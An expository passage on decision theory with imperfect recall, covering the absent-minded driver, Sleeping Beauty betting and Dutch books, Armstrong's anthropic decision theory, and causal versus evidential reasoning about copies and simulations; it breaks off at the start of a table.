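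Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997) is mainly about agents who forget things but never face the same choice twice. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, which he discusses in a modified form, an agent sees a fair coin land and can stop, for a payoff of 2, or go on. If she goes on, she forgets how the coin landed and has to guess. After heads, a correct guess yields 3 and a wrong one −6. After tails, a correct guess yields 4 and a wrong one −2. Her best plan is to stop after heads, and to go on after tails and guess "tails", which yields 3 on average.

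The coin lands heads. She could stop for 2, but she notices that going on and guessing "heads" would pay 3. Battigalli replies that she can't plan to guess "heads", because when the time comes she will have no sign that she departed from her original plan. She will assume she followed it, infer that the coin landed tails, guess "tails" and lose 6. On his account, an agent who reconsiders can change her present act and her acts in situations that the original plan would never have led to, since finding herself in one would alert her to the change. She can't change what she will do in a situation that the original plan led her to expect.

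Piccione and Rubinstein answer that people can sometimes pass on an instruction when they can't pass on the information behind it. An officer who sees the battlefield may not be able to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell them when to fire. Similarly, someone may forget a long report but remember its conclusion.

This is true, but it gives the agent more conditional decisions to choose from. If she can remember one word, her best plan at the outset is to go on after either result and guess correctly, which is worth 3.5. The plan worth 3 is best only if she can't remember a word. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, state the same difficulty precisely. An agent who switches plans after heads and keeps to her plan after tails will guess "heads" in one case and "tails" in the other, although the problem assumes that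 she can't tell the two cases apart.

Halpern and Pass also show that forgetting the plan itself can lower an agent's payoff, even if she remembers the problem and could work it out again. If the payoffs after tails are changed to match those after heads, so that a correct guess earns 3 and a wrong one loses 6, the agent has two equally good plans, each worth 2.5 on average. She can stop after heads and otherwise guess "tails", or stop after tails and otherwise guess "heads". If she won't remember which plan she chose, she can't tell what to guess, so she might prudently stop after either result and get 2.

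### Can the driver reset the next intersection?

Barton Lipman's contribution to the symposium describes the opposite extreme from Aumann and colleagues, in which the driver assumes that any rule he adopts now will also govern his later acts. A rule is then stable only if the driver would choose it again, given the beliefs that come from following it. Those beliefs are α = 1/(1 + p), and putting this into the formula for resetting gives p = (4 − 3p)/6, so p = 4/9. The driver exits with probability 5/9. (Piccione and Rubinstein's response once misprints 5/9 as the probability of continuing.) Evaluated at the bar, this rule is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, so he would give up as much as about 0.15 in payoff to bind himself to the original plan instead.

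Aumann and colleagues think that only wizardry would let the driver control a later act from where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that their critics' assumption is equally mysterious. They ask why the driver, who will face identical circumstances at the next intersection, should treat a change of mind now as an isolated event that tells him nothing about what he will do there. They see no reason to rule out either way of thinking and agree with Lipman that there is no single correct way to model an agent who forgets.

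Aumann and colleagues also complained that Piccione and Rubinstein had not given an explicit scenario containing a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to demanding an explicit barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves. But they offer a scenario in which the driver can control his later acts. At each intersection, a computer program works out the rational rule. The driver then types Y to carry out its answer, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some other probability from then on, without consulting him again. Suppose the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. If he believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, his expected payoff is 1.6 from typing Y and 1.8 from typing N. Only an original program that exits with probability 5/9 gives him no reason to type N, whatever the replacement.

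But the N key is a new option, and the driver at the bar should plan for it. If he types N at random a quarter of the time, his trip is worth 1.375, which is more than the 4/3 he gets by always typing Y. With this plan, he is again indifferent between the two keys at an intersection, so he has no reason to depart from it. The conflict returns only if he can't randomise between the keys, just as it arose when he had no coin.

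Without such a program, it is hard to see how the driver could change the rule for a later intersection without also changing it for the earlier one. He can't carry a new rule forward, because he will forget adopting it. He might expect to adopt it again by reasoning the same way, but then he would also have adopted it at any intersection he has already passed. If his reasoning settles what he does at both intersections, he should compare rules by their expected payoff over the whole trip, as he did at the bar. An evidential decision theorist may still disagree, because she treats her present choice as evidence about where she is and what she does elsewhere, as she would in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

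Piccione and Rubinstein do not recommend resetting the rule. In their original paper they call commitment to the best initial plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they doubt whether the driver's reasoning at the intersection supports that commitment.

Some economists have tested in the laboratory how people behave in this position. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, made participants absent-minded by dividing their attention, and reported that a substantial number of them behaved in line with the paradox. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2014), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, included a treatment that overloaded participants mentally so that they would lose track. When people in such experiments depart from their plan, it is hard to tell why, because they may be confused about the probabilities and not have decided to change the plan.

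### Plans that survive without being best

The driver's indifference at 2/3 is an example of a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if a rule is the best beforehand among all rules, including those that randomise, then the agent will not expect to gain by changing a single act at any point the rule leads to. This assumes that her beliefs match the long-run proportions of visits and that she expects to follow the rule everywhere else.

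To see why, suppose some other act looked better at an intersection. The agent's expected gain from it would be an average of the gains at the places she might be, each weighted by how often she visits it. If she made the act slightly more probable at every visit, the rule's value at the outset would increase in proportion to that average, so the rule could not have been the best one. Battigalli proved that the best plan also passes his broader test, which lets the agent change her acts in situations the plan would never lead to.

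The result does not hold for every kind of forgetting. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a counterexample in which the agent's information does not form a partition. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a case of this kind, in which a driver would recognise the first intersection but can't tell at the second which of the two he has reached.

A plan can also pass the test without being the best one. Lambert and colleagues imagine that the absent-minded driver is running from a policeman. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if he catches her. Suppose he is waiting at the first exit, and a camera at the second guarantees that he will catch her there too. Under the rule "exit", he catches her at the first exit. Continuing once would not help, because she would exit at the second intersection and he would catch her there. So "exit" passes the test because changing only one act gains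 her nothing, although changing both to "continue" would let her escape for certain.

The forgetful guesser has the same problem. If she plans to go on after heads, stop after tails and guess "heads", she earns 2.5 points on average, half a point less than she could. But stopping after heads would earn her 1 point less, going on after tails would make her guess wrong, and guessing "tails" would be wrong because she guesses only after heads. An agent who examines her acts one at a time can therefore get stuck with an inferior plan that she would pay to replace at the outset.

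Lambert and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in examining acts separately. If the policeman can also choose where to wait, there may be no pair of rules that are best replies to each other. Their version has none, because the driver's best reply is always a definite rule, and the policeman can defeat any definite rule he foresees. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can change only one act at a time. In one such equilibrium, the policeman waits at the first exit for a driver who always exits, so guaranteeing an equilibrium means accepting some poor rules.

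Piccione and Rubinstein also identify problems in which an agent can safely reconsider her whole plan. She must never face the same choice twice without knowing it, and she must not forget what she has learned about chance events, though she may forget her own acts. In these problems, a plan is optimal if and only if no complete replan would look better at any point the plan leads to. The guesser fails the second condition because she forgets how the coin landed.

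### Why the trip seems to gain value

One puzzle remains even if the driver keeps to his plan. He values the trip at 4/3 when he is at the bar but at 1.6 when he is at an intersection, although he was certain to reach one. Grove and Halpern pointed out in the symposium that he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while at the bar, but would refuse the same offer once he had set out.

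The two figures differ because one is an average over trips and the other is an average over visits to intersections. In three typical trips, the driver visits the first intersection three times, when the rest of the trip is worth 4/3, and the second intersection twice, when it is worth 2. The five visits have a total value of 8, so the average is 1.6. The average over visits is higher because trips that get past the first intersection turn out better on average, and each of them is counted twice.

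The driver should not use the higher figure to choose a policy. Suppose that at every intersection someone offers him 1.5 to give up the trip. If he expects to refuse at the other intersection, refusing now is worth 1.6, so he refuses. If he expects to accept, he knows he is at the first intersection, where refusing just once is worth only 1, so he accepts. Neither policy can be improved by changing a single act. But from the bar, always accepting is worth 1.5 and always refusing is worth 4/3, so he would pay up to 1/6 there to replace refusing with accepting.

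*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) replaces the driver with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car exits with probability 1/2 at each of the two intersections, which he can't tell apart. At the start, and again at each intersection, he can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of passing both is 1/4, so he expects to lose $5 on a ticket. At an intersection, he puts the chance at 1/3 and expects to gain $3.33. It is puzzling that he declines the ticket at the start when he knows he will want one at the first intersection.

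Aumann and colleagues answer that buying a ticket at the start is like buying one while knowing you are at the first intersection. A ticket is a bad purchase there and a good one at the second intersection. The passenger can't buy only at the second, but he can make it a rule to buy at every intersection. Half the time he gets one losing ticket, a quarter of the time two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time two winning ones. The rule earns −$15 − $15 + $35, or $5 on average. He would choose it at the start and is happy to follow it on the road, so his plan and his later choices agree even though his probabilities change.

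They add that ordinary forgetting can have the same effect on probabilities. Suppose a passenger is on one of three equally likely routes. The first passes a church, the second passes a mill, and the third passes both. He forgets each landmark before reaching the next, so whenever he sees either one, he gives the third route probability 1/2. He is certain to see at least one, so he knows in advance that his probability for the third route will rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The two sightings each have probability 2/3, for a total of 4/3, as with the overlapping answers about the handkerchief.

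Grove and Halpern considered another way of assigning probabilities, which divides each possible trip's probability equally among the intersections on that trip. This keeps the value of the driver's trip at 4/3 and gives the first intersection probability 2/3. But if the driver learned that he was at the first intersection, he would have to give exiting there probability 1/2, although the coin he is about to toss makes it 1/3. The single act would also no longer agree with the plan, because continuing would seem to be worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3.

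Whether the driver learns anything when he reaches an intersection depends on what counts as information. He was already certain that he would reach one, and conditionalizing on a certainty changes nothing. Aumann and colleagues conclude that probabilities can change without new information. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* holds instead that the driver receives the information that his circumstances have changed, even though he expected the change. It also holds that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning the plan.

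Piccione and Rubinstein show how to treat the arrival as evidence by including the time in each possibility. Suppose the time is equally likely to be that of the first intersection or that of the second. If it is the later time, there is a 1/3 chance that the driver has already left the highway, so this possibility has probability 1/6. Seeing an intersection excludes it, and conditionalization raises the probability of the first intersection from 1/2 to 0.6. But the driver was never in this initial state of uncertainty, because at the bar he knew exactly what time it was.

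Even if arriving counts as information, it can't by itself justify a new rule, because the plan only covers what to do on arriving. The prospector could divide the value of her plan into one term for each test result and choose each act separately. But the driver may receive the same information twice on one trip, and his payoff depends on what he does both times. He can use his beliefs at an intersection to correctly weigh a change in one of those acts, but not to work out what he would gain by changing both.

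## How should an agent decide if it is woken repeatedly or copied?

The absent-minded driver can't tell his two intersections apart, and his payoff depends on what he does at both. Sleeping Beauty wakes on Monday, and again on Tuesday if a coin lands tails. She can't tell her wakings apart either, but what she gains at one need not depend on what she does at the other. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

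Halfers say 1/2, because on Sunday she gave heads probability 1/2 and already knew she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads. Armstrong points out that long-run frequencies can't settle the dispute, because we can count either wakings or experiments. Someone who always guesses "tails" is right at two thirds of the wakings but in only half of the experiments.

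The two camps also disagree about what probability she should give heads if she learns that it is Monday. A thirder raises it from 1/3 to 1/2. A halfer who splits the probability of tails equally between the two days, and then conditionalizes, raises it from 1/2 to 2/3. A "double halfer" leaves it at 1/2.

### A coupon at every waking

Armstrong asks how much Beauty should pay at each waking for his coupon, which returns £1 on tails, and leaves open what she should believe. Suppose it costs £x. On Sunday she considers the rule of always buying. Under heads she buys one coupon and loses x. Under tails she buys two and gains 2(1 − x). The rule is therefore worth

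½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she plans to buy at any price below £2/3. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because both give heads probability 1/2 on Sunday.

The calculation assumes that her gains add up, as they do if all go into one bank account. She might instead regard her Monday and Tuesday selves as different people and care about their average gain. The gain under tails is then 1 − x, the rule is worth 1/2 − x, and she plans to buy only below £0.50.

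Either answer also applies to her waking selves under the consistency axiom, as long as her preferences stay the same. If gains add up, her waking selves must buy at prices below £2/3 and refuse at prices above it. This argument does not use the probability they give to heads.

That probability can still lead them to break the axiom. At a price of £0.60, the plan to buy has an expected value of £0.10 on Sunday. A thirder who values each purchase singly expects to gain 2/3 × £0.40 − 1/3 × £0.60, or about £0.07, so she buys. A halfer who values each purchase singly expects to lose £0.10, so she refuses. Always refusing is worth nothing, so on Sunday the halfer would pay up to £0.10 to bind herself to the plan.

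Beauty can avoid this without becoming a thirder. Causal decision theorists value each purchase on its own, because buying now does not cause Beauty to buy on the other day. An evidential decision theorist treats buying now as evidence that she buys on both days if the coin landed tails. An evidential halfer therefore expects ½ × £0.80 − ½ × £0.60, or £0.10, which is what the plan was worth on Sunday.

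| Probability of heads on waking | Decision theory | Expected gain from buying | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Causal | 2/3 − x | £0.67 |
| 1/2 | Evidential | 1 − 3x/2 | £0.67 |
| 1/2 | Causal | 1/2 − x | £0.50 |
| 1/3 | Evidential | 4/3 − 5x/3 | £0.80 |

The evidential thirder pays too much because she counts the second coupon twice, once by giving tails a higher probability and once by doubling the gain. She buys at £0.70, although on Sunday she would expect buying at that price to lose her £0.05 on average, so she would then pay up to £0.05 to stop herself. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both choose as they would have planned on Sunday. Because different combinations of probabilities and decision theory can lead to the same choices, Armstrong concludes that we can't work out either one from Beauty's choices alone.

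### Copies with no earlier self

In a variant that Armstrong takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Beauty does not exist before the experiment. If the coin lands heads, one copy of her comes into existence. If it lands tails, two do, in separate, identical rooms. The consistency axiom does not apply because there is no earlier self.

Armstrong therefore adds a principle he calls "irrelevant outside details". If two problems have identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way in both, however the problems arose. To motivate this, he imagines that Beauty takes a second drug that makes her forget everything before Monday. Someone then offers, for a price, to restore those memories while she decides about the coupon. She has no reason to pay, since nothing she would remember is relevant to the choice. By this principle, the newly created copies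 should act as they would if an original Beauty had gone to sleep and someone had then copied her. That Beauty would have planned to buy the coupon at any price below £2/3, so the copies should buy it at those prices too.

The principle is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with Armstrong's assumption that agents can commit themselves. Suppose the original Beauty makes her later selves buy by leaving money in escrow. Refusing then costs them money but costs the created copies nothing extra, so the two problems have different consequences. If she rewires herself instead, her later selves are not identical to copies that nobody has rewired. The principle connects the two cases only if the later selves would buy without being made to. It therefore can't show that the created copies should buy unless an uncommitted agent already has some reason to.

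Copying also makes it less obvious that gains should be added together. Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty share a bank account, but two copies in separate rooms may each spend their own winnings. If the copies care about average welfare, the price they will pay depends on who else they include in the average. If they include only each other, they buy at any price below £0.50. If they also include ten other people, that limit rises to about £0.65, and it approaches £2/3 as the population grows.

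### Copies that want different things

A selfish copy cares only about her own winnings, so the consistency axiom, which requires shared preferences, does not cover her. Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A physically selfish agent cares only about a particular body, so under heads she does not care what happens if the other copy is the one who exists. A psychologically selfish agent cares about whichever copy exists under heads, but only about herself under tails.

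Suppose that under heads each of the two copies is equally likely to be the one who exists. If both always buy, a physically selfish copy expects ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), or 1/2 − 3x/4. This is half the plan's value when gains were added up, so the limit is again £2/3. A psychologically selfish copy expects ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), or 1/2 − x, the same as someone who averages gains.

| What the agent cares about | Value of always buying | Buys below |
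|---|---|---|
| A cause that all copies share | 1 − 3x/2 | £0.67 |
| Total welfare of the copies | 1 − 3x/2 | £0.67 |
| Average welfare of the copies | 1/2 − x | £0.50 |
| Herself, defined physically | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £0.67 |
| Herself, defined psychologically | 1/2 − x | £0.50 |

The last two rows depend on a third principle, "irrelevant inside details". Identical copies will decide alike, so Armstrong treats their decisions as linked and considers only the outcomes in which both buy or neither does. Under the principle, if two situations give every agent the same payoffs in those outcomes, the agents should decide the same way in both situations.

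Armstrong acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could object that this builds in evidential decision theory. The objection is serious. Under tails, a psychologically selfish copy and one who cares about the average each get 1 − x if both copies buy and nothing if neither does, so by Armstrong's principle they should act alike. But if only one copy buys, the average rises by (1 − x)/2, while a selfish buyer gets the full 1 − x. A causal decision theorist holds the other copy's choice fixed, so the payoffs when only one copy buys matter to her and give her a good reason to treat the two situations differently. At £0.60, a selfish causal thirder expects to gain about £0.07 by buying, while one who cares about the average expects to lose about £0.07.

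Armstrong replies that any agent, even a causal decision theorist, would want others, including her own future copies, to follow the principle. He suggests thinking of it as a deal that benefits all selfish agents. But wanting others to keep a deal doesn't give an agent a reason to keep it herself, especially when the other copy can't find out. The reply shows that an agent would gladly build the principle into her future copies, but not that a copy who lacks it is making a mistake.

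For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong builds a theory on "self-confirming linkings", restrictions on the agents' possible joint actions that come true if both agents believe them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Identical players who believe they will act alike will both cooperate, which confirms their belief. If they believed they would do opposite things, their identical reasoning would lead them to act alike, and the belief would be false. Armstrong's agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the probabilities an outsider would assign.

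### Betting against Beauty

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised in 2004 against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, she pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 if it landed heads. A halfer who values each bet on its own considers them all fair, and would strictly prefer to accept them if the odds were slightly better. Yet she loses 5 overall however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she loses 15 on the Sunday bet and wins 10 on the Monday bet. If it lands tails, she wins 15 on the Sunday bet and loses 10 at each of her two wakings.

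These bets exploit a halfer only if she is a causal decision theorist. An evidential halfer reasons that if she accepts on waking, she gains 10 under heads but loses 20 under tails, so she refuses. Kai Draper and Joel Pust made this point in 2008 and proposed another bet that works whichever decision theory she follows. The bookmaker first tells Beauty that it is Monday. A halfer who conditionalizes on this gives heads probability 2/3, so she will pay 20 for a bet that returns 30 if the coin landed heads. Combined with Hitchcock's Sunday bet, she loses 5 however the coin lands. The new bet does not work against a double halfer, who still gives heads probability 1/2 after learning that it is Monday.

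Conitzer reports that in 2010 Rachael Briggs gave a Dutch book against evidential thirders. We can build a simple one with the coupon, which pays £1 if the coin lands tails. On Sunday, Beauty pays £0.65 for a bet that returns £1.30 if the coin lands heads. At each waking, she buys a coupon for £0.70, as an evidential thirder will. Under heads, she gains £0.65 on the bet and loses £0.70 on the one coupon. Under tails, she loses £0.65 on the bet and gains £0.30 on each of two coupons. She loses £0.05 in either case.

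Briggs also proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books, assuming that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. They are immune because they account for the number of wakings exactly once, causal thirders in their probabilities and evidential halfers in their payoffs. Causal halfers never account for it, and evidential thirders do so twice.

Halfers can therefore answer Hitchcock by rejecting causal decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of halfing, argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for Beauty's problem.

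Conitzer shows that when Sleeping Beauty's wakings differ, evidential decision theory can lead her to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In his example, she always wakes on both days, and two coins determine the colour of her room. The first makes Monday's room white or black. The second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if it landed "opposite".

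| Monday's room | Tuesday's room | Sunday's bet | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. The first three rows are still possible, and Conitzer thinks both halfers and thirders should give each a probability of 1/3. "Opposite" therefore has probability 2/3, and the bet returns 22 on average, so a causal decision theorist won't pay 24 for it. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she accepts in the white room, she would also accept in the black one, because the two situations are symmetric. She therefore expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, and accepts. She also accepts in a black room, by the same reasoning, so she loses 2 in every case.

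On Sunday, the rule of accepting in both rooms is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24, or −3, so she would pay up to 3 to bind herself to refuse. On waking, she mistakenly considers the black room in only some of the cases where she would see it. Seeing white rules out the fourth row, the only one in which accepting in a black room loses money.

She has two ways out. She could deny that her choice in one room is evidence about the other, but the symmetry makes this hard to justify. Or, if she is a halfer, she could ignore wakings in the grey room when she calculates how likely she was to see white. "Opposite" would then have probability 1/2, and she would refuse. Conitzer finds this hard to justify without appealing to the details of the bets, which should not affect what she believes.

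All these arguments also assume that the person who wakes on Monday shares her gains and losses with the one who wakes on Tuesday. Armstrong notes that the Dutch books of Hitchcock and Briggs depend on how much the copies value one another. If two selfish copies each had their own money, the loss of 5 under tails in Hitchcock's example would be the two copies' combined loss, and nobody would need to care about it.

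### Which beliefs fit which decision theory

Choosing Beauty's beliefs by how much they earn her can mislead us about what she should believe. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives an example. Beauty wakes three times, with no coin involved, and presses Left or Right each time. She earns $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it all three times. Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button at the other two wakings. Whichever button it is, pressing Right now earns her $100 more than pressing Left. A causal decision theorist therefore always presses Right and earns $100, although always pressing Left would have earned her $200.

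Beauty would pay up to $100 beforehand to prevent this, although nobody disputes her beliefs about the day. Conitzer adds a coin that leaves the game unchanged 99% of the time and otherwise pays $100 for every press of Left. If she reversed the two probabilities, she would press Left and earn more, but her beliefs would still be wrong.

As with the driver, the conflict is sharpest when she can't randomise. If she can, her best plan is to press Right with a probability of about 0.15, which is worth about $221. If she expects to follow this plan at the other wakings, she is indifferent between the buttons now. But she would also have no reason to deviate from "always press Right" if she expected to follow that plan at the other wakings. So she can keep to the best plan, but she can't find it by considering one act at a time.

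Conitzer then considers games he calls additive, in which coordination does not matter. A game is additive if Beauty's acts do not affect how often she wakes or what she learns, and if each act adds separately to her payoff. He proves that a causal thirder always gets the highest expected payoff in such games, as judged beforehand, and that a causal halfer sometimes does not.

The proof resembles the term-by-term argument for the prospector. In an additive game, a plan's value is a sum with one term for each possible waking. Each term is the probability of the coin result that leads to that waking, multiplied by what the agent's act then contributes. When a thirder wakes, she gives the wakings she can't tell apart probabilities in the same proportions as those in the sum, so she ranks her acts as her earlier self did. A halfer divides the probability of tails between two wakings, which gives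 each of them too little weight.

For example, suppose pressing Left earns 3 at a heads waking and pressing Right earns 2 at each tails waking. A causal halfer expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. But on Sunday, always pressing Right is the better plan, worth 2 against 1.5 for always pressing Left. If Left earned 5 instead, always pressing Left would be the better plan, worth 2.5 against 2. An evidential thirder would still press Right, because she would expect 5/3 from Left and 8/3 from Right. In each case, the agent would pay up to 0.5 on Sunday to bind herself to the better plan.

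Conitzer thinks this gives thirding some merit but does not settle the matter. A determined halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should maximise her expected payoff according to her current beliefs, even if a different choice was best on Sunday. In the coupon example, doing so costs her £0.10.

The main result is weaker for games that aren't additive. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) define general versions of both pairings. Under generalised thirding, the probability of being at a particular point is the probability of reaching it divided by the expected number of visits to all points that look the same. Beauty expects 1.5 wakings, so a heads waking has probability 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. Under generalised double halving, the probability of a whole course of events is its original probability divided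 by the probability that the situation arises. Beauty is certain to wake, so heads keeps probability 1/2.

The best plan passes the test for each pairing. When an evidential double halfer considers changing what she does in a situation, she assumes that she will make the change every time the situation arises. She weights each course of events by its original probability divided by a number that her choice in that situation can't affect, so she ranks the changes exactly as her earlier self would. A causal thirder considers changing one act at a time, and Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that she will find no improvement to the best plan.

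Tewolde and colleagues stipulate that when their evidential decision theorist makes a choice, she holds fixed what she does in situations that look different. This protects her in Conitzer's example of the coloured rooms, because she no longer treats her choice in the white room as evidence of what she does in the black one. But the stipulation substantially restricts evidential decision theory, since choices this similar would ordinarily be evidence about each other.

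The driver running from the policeman had a plan that passed the causal test but wasn't the best one. The evidential test excludes some plans of this kind. Suppose a driver can't tell three exits apart, and only the third leads home. Getting home is worth 6 and any other outcome is worth 0. "Always exit" passes the causal thirder's test, because continuing once would only take him to the second exit, where he would leave and still get nothing. It fails the evidential double halfer's test, because tossing a fair coin at every exit would be worth 0.75, while always exiting is worth 0. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which is worth about 0.89. Every plan that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one, but some plans pass only the causal test.

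Bad plans can pass even the evidential test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent who chooses left or right twice and forgets her first choice before making the second. She gets 1 for choosing left both times, 2 for choosing right both times, and nothing if her choices differ. "Left both times" passes because switching only one choice would leave her with nothing. The 2 could be replaced by any larger number, so there is no limit to how much she might pay beforehand to commit herself to the better plan.

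The two papers also analyze how hard these plans are to compute. Deciding whether any plan reaches a given expected payoff is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A plan passes the causal thirder's test exactly when it meets a standard first-order condition for a maximum, so an agent can look for one by repeatedly making small improvements. This takes a reasonable time at moderate precision. Finding a plan that passes the evidential test is harder in general, but is also feasible at moderate precision when each situation offers only a few acts.

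Lambert and colleagues proved that games with several players always have plans that pass the causal test for everyone, but there may be no plans that pass the evidential test for everyone. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a footballer who must choose a direction twice before a penalty kick and can't remember whether she has already chosen. For some payoffs, whatever pair of plans she and the goalkeeper choose, at least one of them would want to change.

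These results mean that an agent in Beauty's position, with the right pairing of beliefs and decision theory, has no reason to abandon the best plan once she has it. She therefore loses nothing by binding herself to it. But unless the game is additive, an agent who wakes without a plan may settle on a much worse one, even if she makes no mistake by her own standards.

### Predictions treated as copies

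A causal decision theorist could use the same idea in Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the suggestion that a predictor might work by simulating the agent. If so, an agent facing the boxes can't be sure she isn't the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility probability 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the opaque box. If she is the real agent, she loses $1,000 by taking one box. Taking one box is therefore better by $499,500 on average, and she doesn't need to bind herself beforehand.

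Now suppose the predictor is right only 75% of the time, which we can model with a fair coin. On heads, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. On tails, it runs the simulation and acts on the result. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, just as Beauty wakes. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, so for her, taking one box is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying this by 1.5, the expected number of choices, gives $499,000. This equals the difference in expected payoff between the two plans before the coin is tossed, $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both.

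Cooper and colleagues ask how far this method extends. They represent the connection between the agent and another part of the world by a function F(p), the probability that the other part takes an action if the agent takes it with probability p. If F is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients, they can replace it with a finite number of simulations, and the best plan then passes a causal thirder's test. No finite number of simulations can reproduce some other functions, such as F(p) = 4p(1 − p). Because F(0) and F(1) are both 0, the other part must never act when all the simulations do the same thing. At p = 1/2 there is always some chance of that, so the other part would act with probability less than 1, but F(1/2) = 1.

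For other smooth functions, they need to match only the effect of small changes in p, because a causal thirder's test depends only on that effect. They prove that whenever F is differentiable, the best plan passes the test under some beliefs about where the agent might be. If F is only continuous, they can approximate it ever more closely with a series of simulation models, and choose a plan that passes the test in each model so that the chosen plans approach the set of best plans.

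One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora faces her choice twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she acts as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Over the two choices, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation. Her best plan is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, and it passes the test. However, never cooperating also passes, as does cooperating with probability about 0.36, which is the worst possible plan.

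The method fails if F can jump. Cooper and colleagues prove that in one problem, the only best plan fails the causal test under every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The first is that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and thinks that her act makes that copy more likely to do the same. The second is that she gives no probability to being in a situation that can't arise. They also show that they can't drop their assumption that the other parts of the world randomise independently each time those parts act.

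Even where the method works, it probably gives a causal decision theorist no reason to take one box. Many predictors do not run simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction anyway, if the prediction is sure to match her act. But infinitely many sets of beliefs would serve this purpose equally well, so an agent has little reason to hold a belief just because it leads to the best plan. Cooper and colleagues also define the best plan in evidential terms. If the predictor had read the agent's genes at birth, a causal decision theorist making a plan at any later time would still plan to take both boxes.

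The argument also requires the simulation to care about the real agent's money. A selfish simulation gains nothing if the predictor puts a million dollars in a box that someone else will open, so she has no reason to take only one box. The consistency axiom would not require her to either, because she and the real agent want different things.

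## What if the copies learn different things?

The reader who objected to Armstrong's axiom in the comments on *Anthropic Decision Theory III* imagined Beauty rolling a die at each waking. Her conditional decision would then have six entries instead of one, and each roll might give her evidence about the coin.

### A die at every waking

Suppose Beauty wakes and rolls a six. She then knows that a six comes up at some waking, which has probability 1/6 if the coin landed heads and 11/36 if tails. Conditionalizing on this raises her probability for tails from 1/2 to 11/17, or about 0.647. If she values a single purchase of Armstrong's coupon, which pays £1 on tails, she will buy it at any price below about £0.647.

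On Sunday she can work out what to do after a six. If the price is £x, the rule "buy after a six" is worth

½ × 1/6 × (−x) + ½ × 1/3 × (1 − x) = 1/6 − x/4,

because she expects a sixth of a six on heads and a third of one on tails. This is positive at any price below £2/3. The other five numbers give the same result, so her plan is to buy below £2/3 whatever she rolls, as it was without the die.

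At £0.65, her waking self will refuse after every roll, although always buying is worth £0.025 on Sunday. She would therefore pay up to 2.5 pence to bind herself. The mistake is that she has ignored the chance of rolling two sixes on tails and buying two coupons. If there is at least one six on tails, the expected number is 1/3 ÷ 11/36, or 12/11. Including this gives

11/17 × 12/11 × (1 − x) − 6/17 × x = (12 − 18x)/17,

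which is again positive below £2/3.

Tewolde and colleagues assign this corrected calculation to an evidential double halfer. A causal thirder reaches the same limit more directly. She expects twice as many sixes on tails as on heads, so by Conitzer's definition of thirding she gives tails probability 2/3, and she values one purchase.

The correction shrinks as the die gets more sides.

| Sides on the die | Probability of tails after conditionalizing on "this number came up at some waking" | Expected appearances of the number on tails, if it appears at all |
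|---|---|---|
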